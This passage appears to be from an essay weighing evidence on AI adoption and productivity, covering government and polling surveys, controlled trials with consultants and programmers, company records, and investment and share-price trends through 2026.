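Short-term changes in this survey have already misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart a year later and found that, on the broader question, use at companies with 250 or more employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. We don't know what the old question would have shown, but a lasting decline looks unlikely. Later figures may again not be comparable with earlier ones, because since 19 October the survey has called AI "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

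Gallup surveys employees instead of firms. In 2023, 21% of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By autumn 2025 nearly half did, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and 12% used it daily. In August 2026, 53% used it at least occasionally, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

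Surveys of firms can differ far more than this. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. McKinsey, a consultancy, puts the share at 89% in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Over a third of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas most American businesses are tiny, and the Census percentage counts a bakery with three staff and a supermarket chain as one firm each. To interpret an adoption figure, readers need to know who answered, what counted as use and over what period, and whether large firms counted for more.

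### A trial with consultants

Unlike a survey, a controlled trial can separate the effect of AI from what keen and capable people would have achieved without it, because the trial assigns the tool at random.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports such a trial, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in mid-2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. The rest used figures and interviews to try to solve a business problem that the trial's designers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

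On the 18 product tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The business problem went differently:

| Group | Correct answer | Average time | Average mark for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

The researchers summarise this as a 19% lower chance of a correct answer, meaning 19 percentage points. The groups with GPT-4 were wrong more often, but they finished sooner and their answers read better, so a manager who judged by speed and writing quality would have preferred their work. The introduction to prompts didn't help, but each group had about 120 people, so the gap between 71% and 60% could be due to chance.

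Because the designers deliberately chose some tasks that GPT-4 could do well and others that it couldn't, the trial can't show how common each kind is in a consultant's week. The limits of such tools have also changed a lot since 2023. The more lasting result may be that experienced professionals, doing familiar work, often failed to notice when the tool's output was wrong.

### Trials with programmers

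METR's trial of early 2025 is the one sceptics cite most. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. On those tasks, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

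For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results work out as follows:

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (plausible range 102–139) |

The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. This casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The slowdown is weaker evidence about programming in general, because these programmers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, a trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers the same complex task. Those with AI took about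 21% less time, though the margin of error was wide.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning group (with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the newcomers (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

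This can hide a gain. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If she withholds three of the five that AI speeds up, because she doesn't want to do them without it, the trial will measure a saving of only 14% on the remaining seven. The people who benefit most from AI are therefore the hardest to study this way. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

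Because trials have run into problems, company records become more useful. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) follows tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company made coding agents widely available in early 2026. It estimates that engineers who took up the agents completed about 24% more merged pull requests (changes to a program that colleagues have accepted) than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months of the study, so novelty doesn't easily explain it. But the agents were not assigned at random, engineers may have split their work into smaller changes, and Microsoft sells one of the two agents studied.

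Self-reports are higher still. In a survey published in May 2026, METR found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of that gap may be real, because when work takes less time, people take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

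### From saved hours to profit

Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. Most workers (55%) did not use AI for work even once a month. A third said it saved them at least an hour a week, including 9% of workers who said it saved them eight hours or more. That 9% accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These shares imply an average saving of at least 0.96 hours a week across all workers, or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week.

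That would be a large gain for an economy if the reports were accurate and people used the time saved to produce more, but neither is certain. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

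Executives report even less. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. When the Census Bureau asked about jobs in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of answers were "no change" and the rest split almost evenly between more staff and fewer.

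In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. The share that attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant was also flat, at about 6%, which is some evidence that the size of the gains had not grown either.

Some of AI's benefits may not show up in profits. If AI cuts every firm's costs by 5% and competition pushes prices down by the same percentage, customers gain but profit margins stay the same. Some of the money also goes to AI suppliers, and about one respondent in five said running costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. McKinsey's figures also depend on what managers believe, because nobody compared their firms with similar ones without AI.

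The same managers have forecast poorly. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later 14% said it had. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%.

### Three readings of slow uptake

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern because they argue that methods, products and working habits change at different speeds. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, applies their stages to law. Training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a law firm has to decide who checks the tool's work, what to charge and how to train juniors who no longer do the searches.

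Slow adaptation explains why 53% of employees can use AI, but only 14% of employees in organisations that have introduced it strongly agree that it has transformed work. It is weak evidence, though, because organisations would also adapt slowly to a disappointing technology. If flat profits after four years are about as likely for a major technology as for a minor one, they shouldn't change a forecast much.

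Evans asks why most people who use ChatGPT use it only a little. They may just need time. Or perhaps only some people have flexible jobs and look for ways to improve them, and everyone else needs a product that uses the model to do a particular task.

If people need time, occasional users should become regular ones without much help. Gallup's figures fit this, since frequent users rose from roughly half of all users in autumn 2025 to 60% by August 2026. But the products also improved that year, so the figures don't show which of the two explanations is right.

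Microsoft's records are more informative because they let Murphy-Hill and colleagues separate trying a tool from continuing to use it. Engineers were much more likely to try GitHub's Copilot agent if their colleagues used it. Where more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager did, the odds of a first try were 216% higher, which would raise a 2% chance in a given week to about 6%. Colleagues' use mattered less for whether an engineer kept using the agent regularly during the first two weeks. Engineers who wrote the most code were more likely to keep using it, while those who already had an older Copilot product were more likely to try it but less likely to continue. Engineers therefore seem to try the agent because they see others using it, and to keep using it if it suits their work. This favours Evans's product explanation, at least among engineers, though similar people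 may also cluster in the same teams.

The third reading is that weak returns mean the technology itself is weak. People who argue this about programming have relied heavily on METR's first trial. But even Dubach, a commentator who says in a post on AI coding tools that productivity hasn't moved, calls the slowdown it found valid for its setting but "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally". The surveys of executives support this reading better. They show that most firms have not yet noticed a benefit, which is strong evidence against predictions of large gains by 2026, but they don't show why. Poor models, errors that a firm can't risk and unchanged working habits would all produce the same survey results.

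### How long machine learning took after 2012

AlexNet's method is a useful comparison because people now agree that it mattered. McKinsey's surveys go back to 2017. In 2018, six years after AlexNet, 47% of respondents said their organisation used some kind of AI, and in 2022 the figure was 50%. (McKinsey changed its definition of use several times, so small differences mean little.) Adoption appeared to have stalled, but machine learning was already standard in smartphones by 2022. Weak uptake after a few years is therefore a poor reason to dismiss generative AI, although this comparison doesn't prove that generative AI will succeed.

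Eleven years after AlexNet, only 3.7% of businesses told the Census they had used any AI, although the question named machine learning and voice recognition as examples. Even among those with 250 or more employees, the share in late 2023 was no more than about 5%, but Evans had written a year earlier that every big company used machine learning. The question's narrow wording explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that firms bought machine learning inside other products, such as spam filters, fraud checks and online advertising, and the person filling in the form didn't think of these as AI. If generative AI also ends up inside ordinary software, surveys will undercount it in the same way.

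This history supports Evans's idea that most people need a product more than they need time. Few people who use face detection learned to operate a neural network, because Apple and Google built face detection into the camera.

The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly, but not their view that people are slow to start using a technology. Use of AI in McKinsey's survey rose from 55% in 2023 to 88% in 2025, after hardly changing for years. One reason is that people could try ChatGPT without a dataset or a specialist. Cloud computing shows how long organisational change can take. Evans cites a survey of technology executives in which only about 30% of large companies' computing work had moved to the public cloud by 2025, nearly twenty years after Amazon began selling cloud services.

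Counting the firms that use a technology can also hide how unevenly its financial gains are spread. Meta said in 2025 that a new recommendation model had raised by 5% the rate at which Instagram advertisements led to a sale or other result. That is worth a great deal to Meta, but an adoption survey would still count it as one firm. Gains from machine learning after 2012 went disproportionately to a few companies with enormous datasets, so a survey of typical firms would have shown little even while those companies were profiting.

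Counting from ChatGPT's release, generative AI is now where deep learning was in late 2016, before McKinsey's series began. No comparable profit figure exists for that year, so nobody can say whether 37% is ahead of or behind deep learning's timetable.

### Investment and share prices

Heavy investment doesn't prove that AI is useful, because companies may have other reasons to spend. Evans estimates that four technology companies spent about $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, more than the whole world's telecoms industry, but he attributes much of this to fear of missing out. He quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is significantly greater than the risk of over-investing".

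A company that believes this will invest even if it thinks AI will probably disappoint. Suppose that overbuilding would waste $100 billion, while missing a real shift would cost $400 billion. Building then pays off on average if the chance of a real shift is above 20%. The spending shows only that the company puts the chance above 20%, not that customers benefit. Some of the demand is also circular. Evans describes Nvidia putting money into OpenAI, which then uses it to buy Nvidia's chips.

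Share prices depend on how future profits compare with what investors already expected. A standard formula sets a share's value at next year's payout divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the expected growth of the payout. With a payout of $10, r at 8% and g at 5%, the share is worth $333. If investors cut expected growth to 4%, it is worth $250, a fall of 25%. It would fall just as much if they still expected 5% growth but required a 9% return, for instance because interest rates had risen.

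Chip makers' shares fell by about that much in autumn 2026, when the PHLX index that tracks them lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed investors' worries as financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Only the worry about returns has much to do with whether AI is useful, and it is mainly about whether the companies that build AI will earn back what they spent.

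Share prices did not follow what the models could do either. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and two weeks later the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November close. Share prices can also diverge from a technology's usefulness for much longer. Internet shares collapsed after March 2000, but by 2025, according to Evans's figures, about 30% of American retail spending outside groceries, fuel and cars took place online. Many investors who correctly predicted in 1999 that the web would change shopping still lost most of their money.
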